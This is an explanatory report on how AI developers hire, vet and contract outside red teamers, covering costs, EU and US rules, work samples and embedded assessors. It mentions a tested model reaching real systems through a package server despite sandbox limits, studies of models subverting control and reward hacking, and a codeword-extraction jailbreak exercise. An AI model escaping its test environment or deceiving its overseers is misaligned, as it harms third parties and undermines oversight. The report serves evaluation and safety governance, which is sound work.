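Outside specialists and new employees both need time to learn the company's system, which affects whether hiring is cheaper than buying outside days. Suppose an employee costs 400,000 dollars a year and an outside day costs 5,000. Suppose also that the company would otherwise buy four engagements a year, each taking 10,000 dollars of staff time to contract and brief. That leaves 360,000 dollars, enough for 72 outside days, before buying costs as much as hiring. If outsiders spend a tenth of those days learning the system, the company gets only about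 65 useful days, so hiring becomes cheaper at a lower volume of work. But if the company buys 30 outside days to cover the gap while a new employee learns, hiring costs 550,000 dollars in the first year, the price of 110 outside days.

What employees learn also stays in the company for as long as they work there. The calculation leaves out this benefit and the loss of in-house skill when outsiders do all the work.

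Recruiting a rare specialist may take months. A supplier already under contract could start sooner, though it may be busy with another developer's launch. A company should estimate what a week's delay would cost it, because for a large product that could be more than the specialist costs in a year.

A cost comparison between staff and outside specialists can't account for the value of independence. If a customer needs an outside judgement, hiring staff won't provide it, even with 200 days of work a year. Outside firms can also lose their independence when one client provides most of their income.

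Published cost figures are of little help in deciding which work to send outside. Feffer and colleagues found that companies usually disclosed costs such as hourly pay when they used crowdworkers, but not when they used subject experts. They also found that some testers with limited time kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. A lower daily rate is therefore poor value if the tester keeps reporting versions of the same finding.

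### The dispute over compulsory outside testing

Companies and civil society groups disagreed about outside testing when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on AI red teaming in December 2023. A presidential order had called for federal guidelines on the subject. Feffer and colleagues analysed the responses.

Google wanted flexible guidelines and wrote that "external red-teaming should only be required or recommended where necessary and technologically feasible." It also argued that developers need not publish many of the flaws they find, unless users must act to protect themselves or an attacker has exploited a flaw and affected users. Intel suggested starting with technical AI experts and professional red teamers, then adding experts in other subjects as needed, to manage cost and priorities.

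Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, stressed the need for independent auditing and red teaming, and for tools to help external teams do both. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wanted red teams to include people who resemble the system's expected users. Civil society groups often asked for outsiders to take part throughout a system's development, including at the start.

Feffer and colleagues see the companies' comments as reluctance and an attempt to deflect responsibility. That fits Google better than Intel, since Intel's proposal, as summarised, is mainly about the order in which experts join, and professional red teamers can be outsiders. Feasibility is a real constraint, because outside testers need access that a developer may not be able to give them safely. But according to Feffer and colleagues, Google did not explain how to judge what is technologically feasible, so a developer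 could excuse itself from almost any test by calling it infeasible.

Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to something such as engaging third-party auditors, its commitment is evidence against claims that doing so is impractical. A large company's example is weaker evidence of what a small one can afford.

These 2024 comments are more than two years old and may not reflect what Google, Intel or Mozilla would support today. Google uses outside help when it chooses to, as it did in 2026 when its models were among those run in Irregular's environments, but that doesn't show whether it would now accept a general legal duty.

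### How European financial law fixes the mix

DORA, which has applied since 17 January 2025, is much more precise than most AI rules about when a company may use its own testers. It isn't an AI law, though, and a threat-led test would normally include a bank's AI system only if the system supported a critical or important function.

Regulators choose which financial companies must undergo threat-led tests, based on their importance to the financial system and their technology risks. Those companies must test at least every three years, though the regulator can change the frequency. Active testing lasts at least 12 weeks, compared with two or three days for Irregular. However, a bank's testers are attacking a live organisation whose defenders don't know about the test.

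Under DORA, banks that the EU classes as significant must use only external testers. Other companies may use internal testers if the regulator approves, but they must hire external testers for every third test. At the minimum frequency of one test every three years, a company could therefore go nine years between external tests. Legislators allowed internal testers so that companies could use resources they already have, according to a passage in DORA's preamble reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

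The European Commission's standards count a team that mixes internal and external testers as internal, so a company can't meet the requirement for an external test by adding one consultant to its own staff. An AI developer that wants the same protection should have some of its tests run entirely by external testers.

All testers, internal or external, must be highly suitable and reputable and have expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They must be accredited in an EU country or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework. They also need professional indemnity insurance and an independent assurance or audit report on how they manage the test's risks, and must meet further conditions that depend on who employs them.

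| | Internal testers | External testers |
|---|---|---|
| Team | A leader and at least two others, all employed by the company or its group's technology provider for the past 12 months | A manager with at least five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each |
| Competence | A written policy on suitability and training | At least five references, and at least five earlier assignments across the team |
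| Safeguards | The regulator checks that resources are sufficient and conflicts of interest avoided | The regulator can block the contract if the testers don't meet the requirements |

In exceptional circumstances, the standards let a bank hire external testers who don't meet some of the requirements on experience, references or insurance, but the bank must reduce the added risk and record how it did so. This is a useful model for AI, where testers with five years of relevant experience may be impossible to find. The standards also require the testers and the bank's defenders to replay the attack together afterwards.

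### What AI laws and codes require

The closest parallel in AI to DORA's duty is in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), developers that sign must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A developer is exempt if it has already shown the model to be as safe as a comparable one, or if it can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exemption is stricter than what Google asked of NIST, because developers must try to find an evaluator before claiming that outside testing isn't feasible.

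The duty applies to few companies. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) covers only providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk and excludes AI systems, so it would not normally apply to a small company that only builds a chatbot on someone else's model. Developers may also comply with the EU's AI Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

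California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and transparency reports that cover third-party evaluations, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. This duty to report evaluations is weaker than a duty to commission them. But Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that promises outside testing in its framework may therefore turn a voluntary choice into a legal risk, although what counts as a violation remains unclear.

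The Illinois legislature has passed SB 315, which requires independent third-party audits. IAPP's *A view from DC* identifies this requirement as the main difference from the transparency laws in California and New York. Passage by the legislature doesn't by itself bring a law into force. An audit also needn't involve red teaming, since an auditor can examine records and check whether a company followed its procedures without attacking the model.

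A draft federal bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would greatly expand the audit requirement, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that Congress has made limited progress in turning its many AI bills into law.

California legislators are also working on standards for assessors. The 2025 version of SB 813, described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), would have set up voluntary third-party testing panels but stalled. In June 2026, the sponsors of SB 813 and another bill, AB 1405, announced that they would amend the two bills to work together, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026).

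The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says outside assessment would reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. It also says it remains very difficult to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. A company that hires an outsider to satisfy a rule still needs someone on staff who can judge whether the test measured what it was meant to measure.

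## Vetting outside people and firms

Before an outside specialist gets access to a model, staff need to vet the person or firm. A sensible order is to check identity and legal eligibility first, then conflicts of interest, security, competence, and fitness to handle information hazards. The early checks take a few hours and can rule out a candidate before anyone spends days on the later ones.

Each check sets a minimum that every candidate must meet. Most also produce a score, which helps staff choose among the candidates who pass. Keeping minimums separate from scores stops a high score in one area from hiding a failure in another. For example, a firm with 10 out of 10 for skill and 2 for security would average 6, which looks acceptable, but its security would be too weak for it to receive a model without safeguards.

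| Check | Pass or fail | Scored |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and legal eligibility | A verified person or registered company that may lawfully do the work | Nothing |
| Conflicts of interest | Full disclosure, and no tie that rules out this job | How much the remaining ties matter |
| Security | Controls strong enough for the material | How quickly the firm notices and reports trouble |
| Competence | A minimum mark on a work sample | Performance above that mark |
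| Information hazards | Acceptance of the handling rules, and no record of breaking similar ones | Judgement in invented scenarios |

### Identity and conflicts of interest

For an individual, an identity document and a video call are usually enough for the first check. For a firm, staff need its registration details and the names of its owners and the people who will work with the model. They also have to check sanctions lists and export controls, which can restrict who a company may share technical information with. Some content is illegal no matter who is testing. In many countries, for example, a tester may not generate sexual images of children to see whether a model will produce them.

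Whether someone gets a background check depends on what they can access. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, signatories check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or alter an unreleased model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) or the systems that control access to them. A tester who only sends prompts through an API normally has no such access.

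A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to want a particular result. An evaluator might own shares in the developer, have a rival product or hope for a job. Past employment matters too, because evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU code praised UK AISI for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People who make that move may still own shares in their former employer.

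Published conflict-of-interest rules vary in strictness. In 2023 OpenAI listed "no conflicts of interest" among the criteria for its Red Teaming Network, without defining the phrase. The EU code defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches conclusions free from its control. This allows some payment, but the code doesn't say what share of a firm's income counts as dependence. A firm could probably afford to lose a client that provides 5% of its income, but probably not one that provides 60%. For its own scientific panel on AI, the EU goes further and excludes anyone who works for, or has a contract with, any AI provider, which would disqualify every paid red teamer.

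The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, takes a position between these. For embedded assessors, it asks that no leading AI company own or govern the evaluating organisation, that the organisation have no other significant business with such companies, and that it accept no payment that depends on what it finds. A bounty hunter paid only for valid flaws would fail the last condition, as would a firm promised a bonus for a clean report. The firm's arrangement is much worse, whereas the bounty hunter's incentive is harmless when the job is simply to find flaws. A company should therefore apply the strict rules when it is buying independent judgement, but can relax them when it is buying extra attacks.

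### The security of a firm's systems

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and engineers to produce training data for AI developers. Like a red-teaming firm, it holds its clients' unpublished methods and its experts' personal details, though it is not mainly known for red teaming. In March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), attackers used stolen credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The versions were available for about 40 minutes and collected passwords and access keys from the machines that ran them. Mercor confirmed that it was one of thousands of companies affected.

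Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a breach, while OpenAI investigated its own exposure but kept its projects running. Because Mercor served several competing developers, the breach may have exposed the training methods of all of them.

How much the attackers took is less certain. The figures of about four terabytes of data and the details of more than 40,000 people come from the hackers' claims and court filings. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor* reports that a Mercor spokesperson did not comment on whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' and contractors' data. Mercor kept its other large clients after the breach. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers in July and reported talks at twice the company's previous valuation. A developer therefore can't assume that a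 supplier will lose its place in the market after a serious breach.

The stolen data allegedly included recordings of interviews and copies of identity documents. Careless vetting can therefore leave a company holding data that thieves want. Where the law allows, a company can record that it checked a passport, with the date and the checker's name, and delete the copy.

Staff learn more by asking a firm to demonstrate its controls than by sending it a questionnaire. A questionnaire would have been little use against LiteLLM's poisoned versions, and Irregular would presumably have answered in good faith that its test machines were offline.

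| Area | What to ask the firm to do | What should worry staff |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Try to reach a website, look up an internet address and download a software package from a test machine | Any attempt succeeds, or nobody knows who set the rules |
| Logging | Reconstruct a past run that staff pick at random, including who started it and what it connected to | Gaps in the log, or a log that the tested model could edit |
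| Staff access | List everyone who can open client material, then close a dummy account while staff watch | Shared passwords, or former employees on the list |
| Subcontractors | Name every freelancer, company and outside software service that will handle the material | A list that leaves out cloud storage, transcription or shared documents |

Three kinds of connection are worth trying because a firm may block websites but leave another route open. Mythos 5 reached real systems through PyPI, which an engineer might have allowed for convenience. The demonstration shows only that the firm can isolate a machine on that day, so Anthropic's conditions for partners include verifying isolation before every evaluation.

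Checks on a firm's subcontractors should also cover the software it uses. A firm can fix each package to a known version so that its machines don't install new releases automatically, which would normally keep out a poisoned release that is taken down within an hour. Staff should also ask whether the firm stores each client's material separately, with different keys, and whether anyone with the link can open its shared documents.

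The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors should show they can handle privileged access before they receive it. It asks for firmer guarantees when the model they test has fewer safeguards than the released version. Developers have an interest in secrecy, but the EU code, which independent experts drafted, also requires outside evaluators to have appropriate information security.

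A four-person nonprofit may know more about pathogens than any large firm and still fail such an inspection. Working on the developer's machines would remove most of the burden, but the developer could then watch the nonprofit's methods. The EU code forbids signatories to store or analyse an outside evaluator's test inputs and outputs without the evaluator's express permission, and a company that hosts the work would need to convince evaluators that it will comply.

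### Why credentials are weak evidence of competence

A doctorate in virology shows that someone could do research in the field several years ago, but not that they can draw information out of a model or tell a working protocol from one that is well written but wrong. Someone with no degree who has spent two years jailbreaking chatbots as a hobby may be better at drawing out the information but very bad at judging whether a protocol would work.

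Official criteria still rely on credentials, partly because they are easy to check. The EU code gives three indicative qualifications for members of an evaluation team: a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having designed an evaluation method that is widely used or has passed peer review; or three years of work in a relevant field. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Outside evaluators also need experience of evaluating models, whereas OpenAI's network required no experience with AI. The difference is reasonable because OpenAI was recruiting individuals whom its own staff would support. OpenAI also valued things a CV shows poorly, such as fluency in a second language and an underrepresented background.

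References may be hard to get in this field because former clients may be under non-disclosure agreements. A rule like DORA's requirement of five references would also shut out most newcomers. The Frontier Model Forum says that few people combine deep subject knowledge with skill at drawing out a model's abilities, and that external methods vary in quality. Companies that recruit by reputation will therefore tend to compete for the same few specialists.

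### Building a work sample

A *work sample* is a short, paid piece of the real job that every candidate does under the same conditions. Red teamers attack models and judge the responses, so a good sample tests the two skills separately.

To test candidates' attack skills, staff can give them a model whose instructions include a harmless codeword and tell it not to reveal the word. Each candidate gets four hours to extract the codeword and write up the finding. Two employees who don't know the candidate's name then try to reproduce the result from the write-up alone, and grade how well the write-up explains the failure. Candidates who try to go outside the agreed scope fail, regardless of their other results. Staff should set the pass mark before they see any results, and change the task often because candidates may tell each other about it.

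A vetting test should match the job. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a red teamer testing chemistry safeguards, who may need to know unusual notations for a compound. Someone hired to review a developer's existing biology test needs to notice when its questions measure knowledge of ordinary microbiology instead of the ability to make a weapon. At a firm, the people who will do the work should take the vetting test, since the firm's best-known expert may not do any of it.

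For the judging half, two employees independently label each transcript as harmful or harmless. The transcripts they agree on form the test, with their shared label as the correct answer. This makes the test easier than real work, where disputed cases take most of the time, so it helps to also ask the candidate to talk through a few disputed transcripts.

Suppose the test has 50 transcripts, 20 harmful and 30 harmless, and the candidate flags 22 as harmful and is right about 18 of them.

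| | Known harmful | Known harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flags it | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Candidate passes it | 2 | 26 | 28 |
| Total | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The candidate agrees with the known verdict on 18 + 26 = 44 transcripts, or 88%. That figure flatters everyone, because a candidate who flagged nothing at all would score 60%. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

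kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Someone who flagged 22 of the 50 transcripts at random would match the verdict "harmful" in 0.40 × 0.44 = 17.6% of cases and "harmless" in 0.60 × 0.56 = 33.6%, so the chance agreement is 51.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.512) ÷ (1 − 0.512), or about 0.75. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the candidate who flags nothing would get.

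By common rules of thumb 0.75 is a good result, but 50 transcripts give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.94, so the difference in scores alone isn't enough reason to prefer this candidate to one with 0.70.

Kappa also depends on how common harmful transcripts are. Suppose the same person, with the same error rates, reviews 1,000 transcripts, of which 50 are harmful. They would catch 45 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 127 harmless ones. About a quarter of their flags would be right, compared with 82% in the test, and kappa would fall to roughly 0.36.

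Kappa also gives every mistake the same weight. Missing a recipe for a nerve agent lowers the score as much as missing an insult, so staff should read the two harmful transcripts that the candidate marked as harmless. The most awkward problem is that kappa measures agreement with the company's own verdicts. If the staff who wrote them overlooked a kind of harm, a candidate who notices it scores lower. Asking candidates to explain their disagreements guards against this, and sometimes the known verdict has to change.

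### Fitness to handle dangerous knowledge

Good locks don't make someone discreet, and an outside specialist keeps what they have learned after the company closes their account.

Asking candidates how they would handle an invented scenario tests their judgement better than having them sign a policy. Staff might ask what a candidate would do if, on the evening before a deadline, a model unexpectedly supplied a missing step in making a toxin. A good candidate would stop that line of testing, tell one named contact through an agreed channel, and keep the step out of the general report. Asking colleagues to confirm the result would be a poor answer, because it would spread the dangerous information to more people. When vetting a firm, staff can ask to see its written procedure for such findings and an account of how the firm last used it, with the dangerous details removed.

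People can rehearse for interviews, so the company should limit what it reveals even to people who interview well. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need. If a specialist already knows how to make a toxin, the new risk may be that they learn the jailbreak, so the company can concentrate on protecting that.

### Matching the checks to the access

Vetting should depend on what a dishonest or careless outsider could do with the access they are given. A volunteer who attacks a released model has the same access as any customer, so a passport check would mainly deter volunteers. The arrangement below is one way to scale the checks to that risk.

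| Outsider and access | Identity and conflicts | Security | Competence | Information hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer with a released model | Contact details; identity if there is a payment | An ordinary account with ordinary limits | Judge the findings, not the person | A private reporting channel and clear rules |
| Paid expert with a safeguarded pre-release model | Identity, sanctions and declared interests | A company account or laptop | Short work sample | Briefing and a scenario interview |
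| Firm with an unsafeguarded pre-release model | Owners, main clients, named staff and background checks | Demonstrations of all four areas, repeated regularly | Work sample from the named staff | Written procedures and a trial with harmless stand-in material |

The vetting in the last row can take weeks. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and a company that starts vetting when the model is ready will be tempted to shorten the testing, so outside firms should pass the slow checks between launches.

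Approval should also expire. Staff should repeat the relevant checks when a firm has a breach, replaces its named testers or moves to a higher level of access. They should do the same after an acquisition, which brings in new people, systems and interests. Dina reports that Mercor bought a startup in which its own chief executive had invested, in the same month as Mercor's valuation talks.

### Who should approve the testers

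A developer that vets every tester can exclude its critics without saying so. OpenAI's criteria for its network included being "passionate about improving AI safety". A critic rejected on that criterion can't tell whether the company objected to their attitude or to their published work. OpenAI also chose which members suited each project, though it promised to emphasise new perspectives in later rounds.

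A developer that didn't vet outside testers would have to give a model without safeguards to anyone who asked, including people who want a pathogen protocol. Anyone can be allowed to test released models, but a developer or authority has to control access to the dangerous versions.

Dividing the vetting decision reduces the developer's conflict of interest. The developer could keep a veto on grounds of identity, security and information hazards, but it would write the criteria beforehand and give a reason for every refusal. Someone with no stake in the launch date would apply the criteria. A candidate's harsh public criticism of the company would not count as a conflict of interest. The developer can still use security as a pretext, so its board should see how many candidates the company refused and why.

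The EU code's exemption for developers that can't secure an outside evaluator gives them a reason to judge evaluators' qualifications too strictly. A public call open for 20 business days can count as the search, and a developer that relies on the exemption must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. But if the developer decides what "adequately qualified" means, it can avoid outside testing by rejecting every applicant. The European think tank interface had proposed making outside assessment the default, with an exemption only after an equally long search of four weeks fails to find a qualified assessor. That proposal would leave the same gap unless someone other than the developer judged the qualifications.

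The AI Evaluator Forum's letter tries to limit the developer's influence after selection as well. Besides independence, it sets four conditions:

- Developers embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another and with employees.
- Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, subject only to temporary redactions for reasons such as security, privacy and trade secrets.
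- Developers don't retaliate against unwelcome conclusions, including through lawsuits, and funding continues even after such conclusions.
- Evaluators get access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged employees, except for sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

The first of these helps most with selection, since one friendly tester has less influence among four. The fourth condition makes vetting more important, because an assessor with the same access as a senior employee could do as much damage. The letter's signatories include people from METR, SecureBio and other organisations that evaluate models, who would benefit from wider access and steadier funding, though all signed in a personal capacity. The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of such terms in use and describes its adoption as early.

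### Neutral accreditation

If a body independent of both developers and evaluators certified the evaluators, a developer could protect its models without choosing who evaluates them. Interface proposed that the EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, run such a scheme.

The AI Office has proposed a system for scoring outside evaluators on qualification and independence, though it is not yet an accreditation scheme. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help develop requirements for these evaluators, and the office presented its proposal to people from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, which appeared on 21 October, participants responded well but raised concerns,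 and suggested criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The office describes its position as provisional. A public scoring system would make it harder for a developer to claim that nobody qualified was available.

An accreditor needs standards and people who can apply them. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described qualification and accreditation standards as at an early stage. AISI (2026) reports that an international network it belongs to has since completed its first best-practice guidance, which should help. Staffing may be harder. The chairs of the EU code urged the AI Office to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and an accreditor would compete with developers and evaluators for the same experts.

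A scheme can also fail because its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. An accreditor that checked only doctorates and insurance certificates would have the same weakness.

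Established evaluators are likely to help write the criteria, as experienced ones did at the AI Office's workshop, and may unintentionally describe themselves. If only six firms are approved, every developer will use those six, which raises the risk of common-mode failures. Certificates also become less reliable over time. Irregular was working for several leading developers before the 2026 incidents, and an accreditor that relied on its record and paperwork would probably have approved it.

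Accreditation also needs funding. Charging evaluators would favour large firms, while charging developers would bring back the dependence that accreditation was meant to remove. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading AI companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum making the first contribution. Pooling weakens the tie between any one developer and its evaluator, but all the money would still come from the industry, so evaluators would need protection from the companies acting together as well as individually.

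Judging the work instead of the worker would avoid some of these problems. *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that an EU network of evaluators had reviewed outside assessments at a workshop. Peer review can reveal a weak method no matter who used it, and it gives an unknown group a way to build a record, but it comes too late to protect a model that the group has mishandled. Accreditation is therefore most useful for security and identity, where a neutral inspector can apply the same test to everyone and spare a small firm separate inspections by five developers. A general certificate can't replace a work sample, because competence varies too much from one job to the next.

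## Contracts, access and the right to be told

A specialist who has passed vetting still needs a written agreement before the first attack. Much of it can follow the contracts companies already use for penetration tests. AI testing is more complicated because the model itself may carry out the attacks, and the supplier often owns the machines used for the attacks. The clauses below suit a developer that hires a firm to test a pre-release model. Laws on liability and computer misuse differ between countries, so a lawyer has to adapt the wording.

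### Setting the limits of the test

The scope clause lists the systems the tester may attack, the permitted methods and the dates. It also records the developer's permission, because breaking into a computer without authorisation is a crime in many countries. A developer can give permission only for systems it controls. If its agent runs on a rented cloud service or connects to a customer's database, the tester may also need permission from the cloud provider or the customer. The clause should also exempt the tester's accounts from the developer's ban on jailbreaking, or an automatic filter may close them during the engagement.

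Contracts for penetration tests usually list the systems that testers may not access, according to an opinion column in SC Media. For an AI agent, it is safer to list the systems it may access and prohibit everything else. Nobody drafting exclusions for Irregular's tests would have thought of an obscure company whose name resembled the fictional target's. The list should give network addresses as well as names, and staff should repeat the limits in the model's prompt, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do.

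The agreement must also identify the model version, since a result may not hold for another. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" one (presumably without its guardrails) and access to the raw chain of thought. A contract should describe the versions and access in at least that much detail, name every filter the developer has switched off, and require the developer to report any change during the test. Otherwise a developer could publish a reassuring result for a version it never released, or a tester could unknowingly run a model with fewer safeguards than anyone had approved.

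Stop conditions limit the damage when something goes wrong. If a model connects to an address that isn't on the list, for example, the tester should end the run, keep the logs and telephone a named employee within, say, 15 minutes, at any hour. Either side should be able to order a stop without the other's consent. The fee should continue during a justified stop, because a firm that loses money on idle days has a reason to let a doubtful run go on.

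### People, test cases and money

A firm may win a contract because it employs a well-known virologist, then send two recent graduates to do the work. To prevent this, the agreement names the people who will do the testing and requires any substitute to pass the same checks. The developer needs a right to refuse a substitute, but only on stated grounds such as security or a conflict of interest. Without that limit, it could reject a tester for being too critical.

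Ownership of the test cases affects whether anyone can trust the next result. If the developer owns them, its engineers can train the next model on them, and the score may rise even if the model is no safer. If the outside firm keeps them all, the developer's staff can't rerun the test after a fix. One compromise is to give staff a permanent licence to rerun the test cases, forbid training on them, and let the firm hold back a separate set for the next round. The firm would normally keep the general tools it brought, but staff need a licence for any tool the tests depend on.

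A contract can make an outside firm's payment depend on its findings even without a bonus for a clean report. For example, the final instalment may be due only when the developer "accepts" the report. If the fee were $100,000 and the developer held back 30%, the firm would risk losing $30,000 by displeasing the developer. The agreement should base acceptance on whether the report is complete, with requirements such as steps to reproduce every finding, and not on its conclusions.

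According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units in which developers measure use of a model. Working unpaid removes only some of the pressure on an evaluator, because the developer still decides whether to invite it back.

Liability clauses settle who pays if a test damages someone else's system. Suppliers often cap what they will pay at the amount of their fee. Suppose the fee is $80,000 and a model does $2 million of damage to a third party's database. The cap could leave the developer to pay the other $1.92 million. The cap doesn't bind the database's owner, who may be able to sue either the supplier or the developer for the full amount.

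A small nonprofit can't accept unlimited liability, so the parties might agree on a higher cap that insurance covers and make each side responsible for the parts it controls. An incident can still involve parts controlled by both sides. In the January 2026 incident, the open route was in Irregular's environment, but the broken command for ending the task was in Anthropic's software.

When the engagement ends, the firm hands over its findings, test cases, scripts and setup instructions, and the developer's staff confirm they can run the tests. The developer then closes the firm's accounts and revokes its access keys. The exit terms should also cover what happens if the firm closes or is sold. They could, for instance, require it to provide 60 days of help to the staff or new firm taking over.

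Many contracts also require the tester to destroy what it holds. AI tests need an exception, because nobody can investigate an old run if the tester has deleted the logs. The tester could delete dangerous model outputs early and keep the technical record of each run for much longer.

### Three clauses proposed after the 2026 failure

With these terms alone, Irregular's clients would not have learned which of their past runs had an open route to the internet. The SC Media column proposes three clauses to address this: a record of the environment for every run, notice of defects in shared equipment, and a right to have past runs checked.

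The record gives the date of the run, the version of the environment, the network rules in force, the targets, the model and its safeguards. It also identifies any equipment the client shared with others and the stored evidence. The network entry has to describe what the machines actually allowed. If Irregular had copied the intended setting into such a record, every entry would have read "no internet access". This is an invented example for one run of a hacking test:

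| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | R-0317, 4 March 2027, 09:10 to 19:40 |
| Environment | Build 4.2 |
| Network rules in force | Outgoing traffic blocked except to the model's API; attempt to open a website failed at 08:55 |
| Targets | Three simulated machines; fictional company name checked against real domains on 3 March |
| Model and safeguards | Pre-release version 7, cyber filters off |
| Shared equipment | Package server, also used by other clients |
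| Evidence | Log L-0317, kept until March 2029 |

Under an ordinary incident clause, a supplier has to notify a client only if something happened in that client's own engagement, such as a leaked password. The proposed clause also covers a serious defect in any environment or shared service that the client's runs used, even if the supplier discovered it while working for someone else. It excludes faults in equipment the client never used, so the supplier doesn't have to report every bug. Three months after the run above, the client might receive this notice, also invented:

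> **Notice of 9 June 2027.** On 7 June, during another client's test, our engineers found that the package server in build 4.2 could pass requests to the public internet. We used this build from 20 February to 7 June. It handled 60 of your 240 runs, including R-0317 (full list attached). The logs show no outside connections in 48 of those 60 runs and one or more outside connections in 5 others. The logs for the other 7 are incomplete, and we are still looking for copies.

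The record for R-0317 shows that the check at 08:55 missed the fault because someone had tried a website but not the package server. The client now has 12 runs to investigate. It should read the five with outside connections first, and shouldn't count the seven with missing logs as safe. It also needs to reconsider the test scores, since a model with internet access might have looked up an answer.

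Speedy notice is realistic. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July 2026, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later.

A supplier may not recognise a defect as serious, or may prefer to keep quiet. The third clause therefore lets the client ask the supplier to check its past runs for a known defect and report the result. A client that had read about Irregular in the news could have used this right to find out whether its own runs were affected. According to the column, frontier developers can typically get this answer through their evaluator partners, but smaller customers can't.

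The right to a check is useless if the logs are gone. The column warns that suppliers delete old logs, change settings without recording which jobs used them, and assign testing and maintenance to separate teams. Anthropic discovered its January incident in August, so a supplier that kept logs for only six months could have lost the evidence. Two years seems a sensible minimum for keeping logs. The duty to notify and the right to a check should outlast the contract.

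These clauses wouldn't have stopped any of the break-ins, and the column cites no contract that already contains them. Only the client would be told, so the public would still depend on each developer to disclose its own cases, as it did in 2026.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Most contracts between developers and evaluators are private, but several organisations described their terms when OpenAI began a programme of embedded assessors. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for the programme, which it announced on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

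Two of the assessors have explained their conditions in some detail. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes a pilot covering training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists the materials Apollo will receive. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

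| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Question | Do models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them, and would anyone detect it? | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the grading)? |
| Materials | Relevant code and datasets, results of training runs with the available reasoning, and intermediate versions of models | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and documents arguing that a system is safe |
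| Publication | Two reports, subject to redactions | One report, subject to redactions, with no results on internal-only models |

OpenAI may withhold material from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons, or because sharing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Publishing this does OpenAI little harm if its refusals are reasonable.

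OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

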